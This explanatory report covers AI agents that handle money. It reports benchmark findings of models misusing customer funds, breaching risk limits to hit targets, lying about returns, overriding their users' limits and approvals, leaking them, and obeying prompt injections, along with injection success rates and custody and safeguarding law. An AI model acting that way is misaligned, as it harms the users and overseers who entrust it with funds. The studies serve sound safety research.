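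These incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents go wrong. They became known because they were funny, because anyone can read a public blockchain, or because a company had a remedy to sell. If an agent books the wrong hotel on somebody's credit card, the only traces are in private records. The sums are also small by industry standards. Yellow reports more than $630 million in losses from crypto hacks in April 2026 alone, including $285 million from Drift, the exchange in Cobo's first case.

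### A chief executive asked to lend out customers' money

Experiments can measure how often models misuse money, which incident reports can't. The best-known experiment in this area, *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024), is based on FTX. It asked twelve models to play the head of a financial firm who could use customers' money to save it. The researchers work at the Bank of Italy but wrote in a personal capacity. The results are now out of date, because the models were released between November 2022 and January 2025 and their developers have since replaced all of them several times.

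The model plays Naga, who runs a firm that trades seashells. The researchers chose a fictional business so that models would not recognize FTX. Naga may use customers' funds only to carry out their orders. The firm's finances then worsen, and the head of its trading division asks for customers' money to cover a loan. The model can refuse, approve part of the amount, or approve all of it, and the researchers counted either kind of approval as misuse.

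They ran this basic version 500 times per model. OpenAI's o1-preview approved the loan in 10% of runs, GPT-4 Turbo in 41% and GPT-4o mini in 47%. The other nine models approved it in at least 75%. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4o, released six months after GPT-4 Turbo, approved the loan in practically every run, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku approved it in 98%, compared with 78% for Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in the same month as o1-preview, also approved it in 98% of runs.

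The researchers then varied seven features of the story, such as Naga's risk aversion, expected profits and the strictness of regulation. Each feature had three settings, and they ran all 2,187 combinations 25 times on each model. Risk aversion, expected profits and regulation changed the models' choices in the direction an economist would predict, though much more strongly in some models than in others. The settings predicted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers fairly well but GPT-3.5 Turbo's hardly at all.

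The 75% to 100% is not the chance that a real agent would take money from customer accounts. The models only answered a question and moved no money, and a model playing a desperate executive in a story about seashells may simply be acting the part. The models' written reasoning is more informative. Many did not recognize the loan as illegal or unethical, and some that saw a breach of customers' trust treated it as just another business risk. Only o1-preview correctly applied the idea of fiduciary duty, the obligation to put another person's interests before one's own. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on newer models, so it is unknown whether they would do better.

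### Breaking a limit to reach a target

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) is the closest thing to a successor and uses more recent models. Its test, EconSafeBench, has 828 cases in which a model works as a fund manager, a dealer who quotes prices, a financial adviser or lender, a recruiter, or the pricing system of an online platform. The model acts through software tools, for example by placing trades or setting wages, so in most cases a program can compare the actual trade or wage with a legal limit and nobody has to interpret what the model wrote.

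Most of the decisions come in three versions. In the first, the model has a target to meet and nobody suggests breaking a rule. In the second, the user explicitly asks the model to break the rule. In the third, the user's request is proper, but someone else in the story, such as a manager or a client, pushes the model to break the rule.

All eight models broke rules. The lowest rate was 8.5% of actions, for GLM-5 from the Chinese company Zhipu, and the highest was 40.6%, for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 broke rules in 10.7% of its actions. Ling and colleagues left out cases in which a model took no action, so inaction doesn't lower a model's rate. The rates include violations unrelated to customers' money, such as underpaying job applicants, so the results for fund managers are more relevant to custody. In those cases, the model had to keep any single risky asset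 below a fixed share of the fund, for instance 20%. The table gives the share of actions that broke this limit. Its last column comes from a separate, longer simulation that Ling and colleagues ran.

| Model | Only a return target | User asks for the violation | Someone else pushes for it | Long simulation, once the target is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
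| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 42% | 20% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 12% | 90% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 0% | 81% | 100% |

Two models broke the limit in more than 90% of cases when they were only pursuing returns, but no model broke it when the user asked it to. Ling and colleagues compare this to companies whose performance targets leave out the rules, so that employees gradually stop following them without being told to. There may also be a simpler reason, which is that a user who asks a model to exceed a limit has to mention the limit, and that alone may make the model more careful. All eight models would have had a perfect score on a safety test made up only of improper requests.

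The contrast rests on few cases, probably about 16 for each version, which Ling and colleagues ran three times. It also does not hold across the whole test, where six of the eight models broke rules more often when the user asked them to. When setting wages, for example, most models respected the legal minimum if left alone, but paid less in 44% to 100% of cases when the user asked. The contrast does recur when a financial adviser's client mentions that a competitor promises higher returns. The models gave a false figure for their own product's past returns in 31% to 71% of cases without any improper request, but in 12% or fewer when the user asked them to lie.

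In the longer simulation, each model managed a fund for 30 periods and remembered what it had done. Its return target rose every ten periods. All eight models kept to the limit for the first ten periods. After that, no permitted trade could reach the target, and the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, the two most careful models in the single decisions, also broke the limit. In comparison runs of the same models with a fixed target, no model ever broke it.

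The models could have respected the limit and missed the target, as Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did. MF Global's staff had a similar choice in the firm's last week. An operator watching for a slow rise in violations would have seen ten clean periods and then a near-total collapse in compliance. However, Ling and colleagues raised the target in steps, and violations might increase more gradually if the target did too.

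This is better evidence about agents than the seashell story because the models take actions and the comparison run isolates the effect of the target. But it is a simulation with no real money, several of the models were already old, and even GPT-5.4 now has successors.

### Loyalty in a negotiation

An agent may respect every limit on its spending and still cost its user money by disclosing too much. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested models that negotiate for a person over things like refunds, medical bills, rental deposits and the sale of a bicycle. Liu took five duties from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, and turned them into checks that a program can run on a record of the negotiation. An agent must not accept terms worse than the user's limit (loyalty), must stay within its permission (obedience), must keep the user's secrets (confidentiality),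 must not mislead the user about what is on offer (candor), and must pursue the remedies available (diligence).

The test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios. The user's mandate sets two thresholds for the agent. It may accept a good offer at once, must ask the user about a middling one, and must never go below a fixed minimum. The opponent is a program that follows set rules, so it is the same for every model. If the agent reveals the user's minimum, the opponent offers exactly that amount and does not change its offer. A run succeeds if the agent reaches the right outcome, which may be no deal, without breaching its duties of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality.

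Seventeen models succeeded in 6% to 75% of runs, while a simple program that Liu wrote by hand succeeded in 92%. When Liu made that program add one sentence stating the user's minimum, it lost all the gains it had been negotiating. The models revealed the user's minimum in 2% to 80% of runs, depending on the model. Even Google's Gemma-4-26B, which had the best score, sometimes revealed it. In one dispute, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165, but added that its client would complain to the authorities unless she got at least $145. The provider settled at $145.

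The models reached 13,755 agreements, but 48% of these involved at least one breach. In 2% to 23% of runs, models accepted an offer without the approval they needed or shared a document without permission. In some scenarios the user raised the minimum partway through, and 13% of the agreements that followed met only the old minimum. Users therefore cannot assume that an agent will act on the change when they narrow its permission.

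Liu also tested remedies, but only on one model. Adding a checklist of duties to the instructions made no significant difference. A separate program blocked nearly all unauthorized agreements but did not affect disclosure, because it did not read the agent's messages.

The figures don't show how the best models would behave. Liu tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, with at most 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and ran them with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set low. The opponent was also harsher than current AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

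### How often planted instructions work

In some of Liu's scenarios, the opponent's message contained a prompt injection, an instruction to hand over the user's identity details or accept the offer. The models obeyed in 5% to 57% of the runs in which they received one. The leading developers run similar tests on their own models and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. The rates they report are now mostly much lower.

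Some prompt injection success rates were high even in early 2026. VentureBeat reported results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A success rate therefore means little without the setting and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters a great deal when agents handle money, because an attacker who fails to trick a shopping agent can usually change the text and try again.

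By July, test results had improved sharply. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 scenarios in which it used a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. OpenAI's August figures for its GPT-5.6 models show that instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages worked in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts, depending on the model, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The companies used different attacks and counted attempts differently, so the figures do not show which company's models are safer.

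Even a rate of two or three percent matters for a payment system. If 10,000 shopping agents read a page with a planted instruction and 2% of them follow it, that one page causes 200 wrong payments. The real number could be far lower or far higher, because agents that run on the same model tend to have the same weaknesses. One planted instruction may work on most of them, and another on none.

The percentages also come from the developers' own test environments and, as TechRepublic notes, are not the probability of a breach in real use. Newer models may do better. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model, released in September, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. But jailbreaks are attempts by users to get around a model's rules, a different problem from text planted by an outsider.

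A test of one model can also miss a weakness in how several programs interact. In the first Bankr incident, both models could have scored very well on tests of resistance to prompt injection, and the money might still have been lost.

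## When the operator of an agent legally counts as a custodian

A firm that looks after other people's money usually has to keep it separate, check its records and let outsiders inspect them, but most of these duties apply only if the firm meets a legal test. Some tests depend on whether the firm has the money, and others on whether it could move the money. An operator with delegated access can meet the second kind of test even if no user's money enters its accounts.

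A program cannot owe legal duties, so any custodial duties fall on its operator. Each legal test for custody covers only certain kinds of business. For example, a company whose agent buys groceries is not an investment adviser, so the US custody rule for advisers does not apply to it, no matter how much the agent can spend.

### US investment advisers: the power to withdraw

The custody rule, Rule 206(4)-2 under the Investment Advisers Act, applies to advisers that are registered, or required to be registered, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An operator that charges a fee for an agent to manage people's portfolios could well be such an adviser. The Code of Federal Regulations (2007) defines custody as holding client funds or securities, directly or indirectly, or "having any authority to obtain possession of them". That includes any arrangement, such as a general power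 of attorney, under which the adviser can withdraw a client's assets by instructing the bank or broker that holds them. An adviser with custody must keep the assets with a qualified custodian, usually a bank or broker, and in most cases undergo surprise examinations by an accountant.

When the SEC revised the definition in 2003, it explained that an adviser has custody if it can control client assets for purposes other than authorized trading. An agent that can only buy and sell inside a brokerage account therefore does not give its operator custody. This makes more sense for shares in large companies, which stay in the account and have a market price, than for obscure crypto tokens. An attacker could create a worthless token and trick the agent into buying it from them at an absurd price, and the theft would look like a trade in the records.

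An operator is more likely to have custody if its agent logs in with the user's password. Under the SEC's *Staff Responses to Questions About the Custody Rule* (2017), an adviser with the password to a client's pension account has custody if the password lets it withdraw money or send it to an account that is not in the client's name, even if it never does so. Moving money between the client's own accounts does not count if the client has authorized this in writing and identified the accounts. An agent that sweeps spare cash into its user's savings account could stay within that exception, but only if its credentials allow nothing more.

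Most payment agents resemble advisers with a standing instruction, under which a client tells a bank or broker to accept the adviser's orders to pay certain people. In 2017 a trade association asked the SEC's staff to confirm that this was not custody, since the adviser only carries out the client's wishes. The staff disagreed, in a letter titled *Investment Advisers Act of 1940* (2017). Under that letter, the result depends on how much the adviser may decide:

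- If the adviser has no discretion over the payee, amount or timing, it does not have custody.
- If the client has fixed the payee but the adviser chooses when or how much to pay, the adviser has custody. The staff will not insist on a surprise examination if the arrangement meets seven conditions.
- If the adviser can choose or change the payee, it has custody and gets no relief.

The conditions would suit an agent's mandate quite well. The client must sign an instruction naming the payee, authorize the adviser in writing, and be able to cancel the instruction. The bank or broker must verify the instruction, notify the client after each transfer, and reconfirm the arrangement every year. The adviser must not be able to change the payee's details and must keep records showing that it is unrelated to the payee.

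An agent that pays an electricity bill in full on the due date has no discretion over the payee, amount or timing. An agent that books a hotel in Lisbon under a $400 cap chooses all three. If it needs no approval and its operator is an investment adviser, the operator has custody despite the cap, because the definition of custody has no exception for small sums.

### Custody by accident

An adviser can also acquire custody through a contract it has never seen. Winston & Strawn's *Beware of Custody Traps for the Unwary* explains that, under 2017 SEC staff guidance, an adviser has custody if the client's agreement with the custodian lets the adviser withdraw assets. This applies even if the adviser is not a party to that agreement and its own contract with the client forbids withdrawals. The National Law Review quotes one such clause, which lets the adviser tell the custodian to disburse cash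 "for any purpose".

The staff later granted relief to advisers that have no copy of the agreement and no reason to know what it allows, but not to advisers that recommended, requested or required the custodian.

The same problem could easily arise with software. An operator might promise that its agent will only buy train tickets, while the token it receives from the bank permits payments to anyone. By the staff's reasoning, what the token actually permits would determine whether the operator has custody. An operator that steers users to a partner bank would also find it hard to claim the relief. The practical remedy is for the custodian to enforce the limit, which also protects the user better than a promise.

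### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Whether the power to trade counts as custody has been disputed for several years. In 2023 the SEC proposed that discretionary trading authority alone should trigger the custody rule, according to Katten's *SEC Proposes Amendments to the Custody Rule*. An adviser using a trading agent would then have had custody duties even if the agent could not withdraw money. The law firm Bressler (2026) recalls a "roar of opposition" from the industry, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Later that year, SEC staff agreed not to recommend enforcement action against advisers that keep clients' crypto with state-chartered trust companies, if the advisers check the company beforehand and every year (Dechert, 2025).

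The SEC issued a new proposal on 1 October 2026. It aims to let advisers trade at their own discretion without triggering the heavier custody requirements, according to Shaw's *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading* (2026). It would also let advisers hold clients' crypto themselves in limited circumstances, as HedgeCo.Net's *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026) reports. An operator that is also an adviser could then both run the agent and keep the keys, with no independent custodian to notice a wrong transfer. The proposal is not yet law, and PolicyRisk's *Investment Advisers Get Rule Extension for Secure Client Funds* (2026) gives 7 December 2026 as the deadline for comments.

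### Britain: holding money and holding a mandate

British rules for investment firms distinguish between holding a client's money and being able to give orders about it, while the SEC's definition combines the two. The rules are in the Client Assets Sourcebook (CASS) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. A firm that receives or holds money for a client in the course of investment business generally has client money and must segregate it. A firm that can only give orders about money held elsewhere has a mandate, which is covered by chapter 8 of CASS.

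Under chapter 8, a mandate is any means of controlling a client's assets or liabilities that the firm obtained from the client with consent. It must let the firm instruct someone else, such as the client's bank, without involving the client further. The mandate can be a signed document, a clause in a longer contract or, for most investment business, spoken permission that the firm keeps on record. Authority to take on debt in the client's name also counts, so the definition covers an agent that can borrow for its user as well as one that can spend the user's savings.

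A firm with mandates must keep a current list of them, including any conditions the client or the firm's managers have placed on their use. It must also have a record of every transaction under each mandate, controls that keep those transactions within the authority given, and written procedures for giving and receiving instructions. If an attacker took over an agent, the operator could use this list to see whose permissions to cancel and which banks to call.

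The phrase about the client's further involvement makes approval settings legally significant. An operator may not have a mandate if its agent has to wait for the user to approve each payment, but it probably does once the user turns approval off. Robinhood's American customers can already turn off approval for trades by their in-app agents. A British firm with a similar setting would need software that updates its list of mandates whenever a user changes the setting.

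Chapter 8 suits delegated access better than the SEC's rule does, because its duties are designed for a firm that has power over money it does not hold. But it covers only investment and insurance business. Payment law governs an agent that only pays bills or shops.

### Payment law: starting a payment and holding the funds

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 also distinguish the power to move money from possession of it, but either can require a license. According to Buckingham Capital Consulting, a firm may need FCA authorization if it receives customers' funds or runs payment accounts, and also if it only initiates payments from accounts held elsewhere. A firm that initiates payments must never hold the payer's funds in connection with that service. An operator that connects to users' banks through open banking may therefore need a license even if it never holds their money.

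The same consultancy notes that a business can stay outside direct regulation if it supplies technology to a regulated institution and does not provide the payment service itself. The regulations exempt technical services that never take possession of the money, but not services that initiate payments. So if a software company builds the agent and a bank offers it to its own customers, the bank is probably providing the regulated service. If the software company offers the agent directly and sends orders to many banks, the company probably needs its own authorization.

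Agents that use card tokens are harder to classify. The merchant's bank normally starts a card payment by requesting the money, so an agent that hands over a token resembles a shopper at a till more than an open-banking firm.

Most American states license money transmitters, firms that receive money in order to send it on. An operator that holds prepaid balances is likely to need these licenses or a licensed partner. An operator that only sends instructions to the user's own bank usually receives no money to transmit.

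### Crypto wallets: who can act alone

For crypto, the most detailed American guidance comes from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau responsible for anti-money-laundering rules. In May 2019 it set out four questions for deciding whether a wallet provider is a money transmitter:

- Who owns the value?
- Where is it stored?
- Does the owner deal directly with the payment network?
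- Does the provider have total independent control over the value?

A provider that keeps customers' coins and moves them on request is a transmitter and must register, unlike a company that supplies software for people to store their own keys.

FinCEN's classification of a provider determines its registration and anti-money-laundering duties, but not whether it must segregate users' coins, so it is only a rough guide to custody. The European Union's crypto regulation, MiCA, comes closer to a custody test because it covers firms that safeguard or control clients' crypto or the means of access to it, such as private keys.

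The SEC's custody rule can apply to wallets, but only if the coins in them are client "funds or securities". According to Katten, the SEC implied in its 2023 proposal that most crypto probably already meets that description.

The table applies these tests to the three arrangements. It assumes that the operator is in the kind of business each law covers.

| Test | Operator-held money | Delegated access | Wallet control |
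|---|---|---|---|
| US custody rule for advisers | Custody | Custody if the agent can choose whom to pay; none if it can only trade | Custody if the operator can transfer the coins and they are funds or securities |
| UK client-assets rules | Client money | A mandate, if the agent can act without the user's further approval | A poor fit for a wallet that the operator signs for directly, since a mandate means instructing someone else who holds the asset |
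| UK payment law | Authorization to provide payment services | Authorization to initiate payments from bank accounts; card tokens are less clear | Mostly outside, since crypto does not usually count as "funds" |
| FinCEN's crypto guidance | Money transmitter if the operator accepts users' crypto and sends it on | Probably not a transmitter if an exchange holds the crypto and the operator only sends instructions | Money transmitter if the operator has total independent control; not if only the user has the key |

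### One of two signing keys

Suppose a user keeps $5,000 in stablecoins in a wallet with two signing keys, one held by the user and the other by the operator. Whether the operator is a custodian depends on how many signatures the wallet requires and on who really controls the user's key.

If every transfer needs both the user's and the operator's signatures, the operator can't take the money on its own. Under FinCEN's guidance, which covers almost exactly this case, a provider that only adds a second key to the owner's is not a money transmitter. The operator would probably not have custody under the SEC's definition either, because it has no authority to obtain the coins without the user. But it can block transfers, and if it goes bankrupt and someone wipes its servers, the user still owns the money but can't spend it. A third key, which the user stores offline, solves this if any two of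 the three can sign.

If either the operator's or the user's signature is enough to move funds, the operator can empty the wallet by itself. That looks like independent control even though the user has the same power, and it clearly fits the SEC's phrase "any authority".

People use agents to avoid signing every payment, so many users would want their own key to sign automatically, perhaps for up to $100 a day. The operator can then move that much with no further decision by the user. A lawyer could argue that the user's software still makes the decision. That argument has some merit if the software runs on the user's phone and can refuse a request. It has very little if the user's key is on the operator's server and signs whatever the operator's policy engine approves, because the operator then controls both keys.

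A useful test of any such design is whether the operator's staff, or a thief in control of its systems, could send the money today without the user doing anything new. The test should also cover affiliates' staff, because the SEC's definition of custody extends to firms under common control with the adviser. An operator is therefore unlikely to avoid custody by giving the second key to a sister company.

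### The FCA's guidance of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which builds on existing law and sets out what the FCA expects of regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build or buy an AI system, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). They must also show that they understand how much autonomy the system has and what controls it needs, in normal conditions and under stress.

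The UK's finance watchdog has warned technology companies that calling themselves technology providers does not remove the need for authorization, because Parliament sets the boundary of regulation. The activities that may need authorization include payment services, credit broking and financial advice. Some products will need it at launch and others later, as they develop, Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*. An app that starts by displaying bank balances could cross the boundary with an update that lets it pay bills, so an operator needs to repeat its legal assessment whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

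The guidance also concerns firms that have no agent of their own. They should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent or made from a wallet it controls, and what liabilities might follow. The FCA did not answer that question. Some banks have already taken a position. Royal Bank of Canada decided in October to block outside personal agents from direct access to its online banking, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026).

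The FCA advised consumers that they can grant an agent authority by approving each transaction or by letting it work within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). Under chapter 8 of CASS, that choice could decide whether an investment firm has a mandate. A few days later, the FCA outlined good and poor practice for firms and again called for clear limits on agents, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026).

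### Software that the user runs alone

One objection to tests based on power is that they could cover people who have no power over users' money. A programmer might publish a free agent, which a stranger downloads and runs at home with a signing key that nobody else has. If the programmer needed a license because the software can move money, he would owe duties over funds he cannot see or control. He would probably stop publishing the agent, and the stranger might switch to a hosted service that keeps users' keys.

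Bressler makes a related complaint about human advisers, who can have custody merely because they follow a client's standing instruction or deduct their fees automatically, even though a bank or broker keeps the assets. The firm doubts that treating this as custody still protects investors, now that custodians have automated controls and constant surveillance. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce has stressed that investors should have the right to hold their own keys where appropriate.

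Read properly, the crypto tests already exclude the programmer. FinCEN does not treat suppliers of non-custodial wallet software as money transmitters, because only the user has independent control of the wallet. MiCA's preamble likewise excludes providers of non-custodial wallets. The SEC's definition of custody requires authority to obtain a client's assets, which publishing code does not confer.

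The main disputes will be over whether only the user can move the money. A program on someone's laptop may send each request to a model on a company's servers, install updates automatically or back up its key to the developer's cloud. The backup is the clearest problem, since anyone who can read it can take the money. Automatic updates are less clear. A developer could in theory release a version that empties every wallet, but most software companies have similar power over their customers' computers, and nobody calls them custodians. A sensible test would be whether the developer can cause a transfer in the ordinary running of the service, without breaking its own terms or the law.

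Someone who runs an agent alone may also have no regulated firm to turn to if it goes wrong. This gap is one reason regulators are looking beyond custody, though licensing the programmer would not close it. The Mills Review, an FCA study of how AI will change retail finance by 2030, recommended that the FCA examine within three to six months how consumers use general-purpose models for savings, investments and debt. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA should then decide whether to amend its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary of regulation or leave things as they are.

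## Keeping users' money separate

An operator that holds users' money must keep it separate from its own, both legally and operationally. Legal separation means that the money still belongs to the users, or that the law reserves it for them, so the operator's other creditors cannot claim it if the operator goes bankrupt. English and American law often does this with a trust, in which one person has formal title to money but must hold it for someone else's benefit. Operational separation means that users' money is kept in its own bank accounts or wallets, with its own keys, where the staff who pay the operator's bills cannot reach it.

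Users' money needs both legal separation and controls that stop others from taking it. FTX's terms said that customers kept title to their crypto, but its affiliate could take the coins anyway, which left customers with a good legal claim to assets that were gone. Another operator might keep money in a separate account labeled "customer funds" and never misuse it, but neglect to create a trust. If that operator then fails, a court may treat the account as one of its own assets.

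### What happens without a trust

Suppose an operator goes bankrupt owing its users $1,000,000. It has $900,000 in a separate account and never set aside the other $100,000. It also has $100,000 of its own, and owes another $1,000,000 to its landlord, its cloud provider and other creditors, none of whom has collateral. The table shows what a user with a $2,000 balance would receive, before bankruptcy costs.

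| Legal status of the separate account | User owed $2,000 receives | Other creditors receive in total |
|---|---|---|
| No trust and no priority for users | $1,000 | $500,000 |
| Trust over the account | $1,818 | About $91,000 |
| Users come first, and the operator's own assets fill the gap | $2,000 | Nothing |

Without a trust, the separate account makes no difference, and everyone shares the remaining $1,000,000. If the account is held in trust, the user gets $1,800 from it, then claims the missing $200 as an ordinary creditor and receives a small share of the operator's own assets.

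British courts had to choose between these outcomes after the payments app Ipagoo collapsed in 2019. Ipagoo had received about €3.8 million, £236,000 and $266,000 from customers, and its administrators could not tell whether it had safeguarded any of that money. The Court of Appeal's *In the Matter of Ipagoo LLP (In Administration)* (2022) rejected the FCA's argument that the money was in trust, because "mere segregation is insufficient to create a trust". The judges also noted that a trust would entitle customers to any interest, which the law does not let such firms pay. But the regulations put these customers ahead of all other creditors, and the court ruled that the firm's general assets must make up whatever it had failed to set aside, which is the outcome in the last row of the table.

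In January 2023 a bankruptcy judge ruled that the coins in interest-paying accounts at Celsius, an American crypto lender, belonged to Celsius, because customers had accepted terms that transferred title. The ruling affected about 600,000 accounts, which held $4.2 billion when the firm collapsed. Celsius also offered custody accounts whose terms left title with the customer, and the judge treated those coins as the customers' property. An operator that pays interest on idle balances may well use terms like those of the interest-paying accounts, so users have reason to check who owns the money before turning that feature on.

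American users of prepaid balances have less protection than British ones. In a review for the British Treasury, *Final report of the Independent Review of the Payment and Electronic Money*, Plainer (2025) writes that the United States has no special insolvency procedure for non-bank payment firms. Plainer considers American customers especially exposed if the firm has not separated their money by trust or contract.

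### US futures: the broker's own money as a cushion

The rule that MF Global broke is still the basis of customer protection in US futures markets. The CFTC's *Futures customer funds to be segregated and separately accounted for* (2013) requires brokers to keep customers' funds "separately accounted for and segregated as belonging to futures customers". Brokers may pool many customers' funds, and the bank that takes the deposit signs a letter acknowledging that the money belongs to customers. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of each trade, also pool customers' funds. Their version of the letter calls the account a "Futures Customer Omnibus Account" in the August 2026 text reposted by CustomsMobile.

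As at MF Global, the broker also keeps some of its own money in the pool to cover shortfalls. If it owes customers $1,000,000 and has added $50,000, the pool can lose $40,000 to an error or a customer's unpaid debt and still cover everyone. Another rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, "Use of customer funds restricted" (2017), prohibits the broker from using one customer's money to support another's trades. If the broker fails, futures customers are paid before its general creditors and share the pool in proportion to what each is owed.

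One drawback of the cushion is that it gives the firm a lawful reason to take money out of an account full of customers' funds. Since MF Global's failure, the CFTC has required a broker that wants to take out more than a quarter of its cushion between one daily calculation and the next to get written approval from a senior executive and to notify its regulators.

For cleared swaps, another type of derivative, the CFTC adopted a compromise in 2012 that would suit some agent platforms. The clearing house can keep customers' collateral together in one account, but it must record each customer's share and cannot use that share to cover another customer's default. This keeps one customer's trading losses from falling on the others. If the broker itself has stolen from the pool, customers still share the loss.

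### US stockbrokers: the reserve formula

American stockbrokers do not have to set aside every dollar that customers leave with them. Under the SEC's customer protection rule, a broker adds up its customer credits, which are mainly the cash it owes customers. It subtracts its customer debits, mainly loans to customers that are secured by their shares. If the result is positive, the broker must put at least that amount into a special reserve account for customers:

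*Required deposit = customer credits − customer debits, when positive*

A broker that owes customers $1,000,000 in cash and has lent other customers $700,000 against their shares must deposit $300,000. If its loans grow to $1,100,000, it deposits nothing. The actual formula has more items and counts slightly less than the full value of the loans, but the principle is that customers' cash may finance other customers' secured borrowing but not the broker's own business. A broker can't reduce the deposit by making unsecured loans, which may never be repaid. Brokers traditionally did the calculation weekly, but amendments that the SEC adopted in December 2024 require large brokers to do it every business day.

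An operator whose agent shops or pays bills makes no secured loans, so its debits are zero and the formula would require it to set aside everything it owes. The brokerage rules therefore don't justify a smaller reserve for such an operator.

### Britain: a trust for investments, priority for payments

British investment firms hold client money under a trust that the FCA's rules create automatically. Payment firms and issuers of electronic money (prepaid balances that other businesses accept as payment) follow a different regime called safeguarding. Simmons & Simmons' *E-money firms* notes that the safeguarding rules do not expressly create a trust. A British operator that took prepaid balances for a shopping agent would probably come under safeguarding, or use a partner that does. A firm that only initiates payments from users' own bank accounts is exempt because it doesn't hold their money.

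On 7 May 2026, the FCA made the long-standing duty to safeguard much more detailed. Its *CASS 15 Payment services and electronic money* (2026) requires firms to prevent any use of customers' funds for the firm's own account. Firms must keep those funds segregated from the moment they receive them and, by the end of the next business day, put them in a designated account or invest them in safe assets. A deposit that arrives on a Friday may therefore not reach the designated account until Monday evening, and an agent can spend a lot over a weekend.

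Unlike an American futures broker, a British payment firm can't leave its own money in the account as a cushion, because the account may hold only safeguarded funds. The bank must also countersign a letter, using the FCA's template, that gives up any right to take customers' money for the firm's debts, such as an overdraft.

Firms can buy insurance or a guarantee instead of segregating users' money. It has to pay in full if the firm becomes insolvent, even if the firm's own directors caused the failure by fraud. More than 95% of firms segregate instead, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA proposals for revisions to the safeguarding regime for payments firms* (2024).

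Before the new rules, payment firms that became insolvent between early 2018 and mid-2023 had an average shortfall of 65% of what they owed customers, according to the FCA's *Changes to the safeguarding regime for payments and e-money firms* (2025). A firm with that shortfall would have set aside only £700 for a customer owed £2,000. The figure covers only firms that failed, which were probably worse run than average, and excludes anything administrators later recovered from the firms' other assets. The law already required these firms to safeguard customers' money, so the main problem was that they had not done it.

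Plainer found that customers of a failed firm also often wait at least twelve months for their first payout under a special procedure introduced in 2021, and the cost of returning the money comes out of the customers' pool. This is a serious problem for small balances, because an administrator may have to trace and verify thousands of people who are each owed a few pounds. The users of a shopping agent could easily be in this position. British deposit insurance does not cover the failure of a payment firm, although it may help if the bank that holds the money fails.

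The FCA had proposed to go further by imposing a trust over safeguarded money and requiring that it arrive directly in a designated account. Firms objected to the cost, and the FCA put both ideas on hold. It plans to review the current rules after a full audit period, which should end around the last quarter of 2027, according to The Payments Association's *The FCA’s new safeguarding rules*. The government is separately considering moving the safeguarding requirements from legislation into the FCA's rulebook, according to HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026).

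A trust could still be useful after the Ipagoo ruling, which gives customers first claim on the firm's other assets, because a firm that has failed to safeguard 65% of customers' money may have few other assets left. A trust would also let customers trace their money into accounts where it didn't belong, which was part of the FCA's argument in the Ipagoo case. It would not replace money that the firm had already spent.

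### The EU, and the new rules for crypto

British safeguarding rules come from EU law and remain similar to it. Payment firms in the EU must also segregate or insure customers' funds, and segregated funds must be protected from the firm's other creditors, though how this works depends on national law. Plainer reports that Germany has recently clarified that segregated funds are outside the insolvent firm's estate, but that it has no special procedure for returning them quickly. The EU is replacing its payments legislation and had reached a provisional agreement on the new texts by July 2026.

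For crypto, the EU's MiCA regulation requires custodians to keep clients' coins separate from their own on the blockchain and beyond the reach of the custodian's creditors. A custodian can pool different clients' coins as long as it keeps a register of what each client owns. The rules took effect at the end of 2024, and the transitional period for existing firms ended on 1 July 2026.

Britain is nearly three years behind, with its new regime for crypto firms starting in October 2027. PYMNTS's *FCA Begins Vetting Crypto Companies for UK Market Access* (2026) reports that the FCA has begun to accept applications. HM Treasury distinguishes payment safeguarding, which protects an amount of money, from crypto safeguarding, which is about storing and controlling a particular asset. The difference affects what customers get back if a firm fails. FTX's customers, for example, were repaid in dollars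 at 2022 prices rather than in the crypto they had held.

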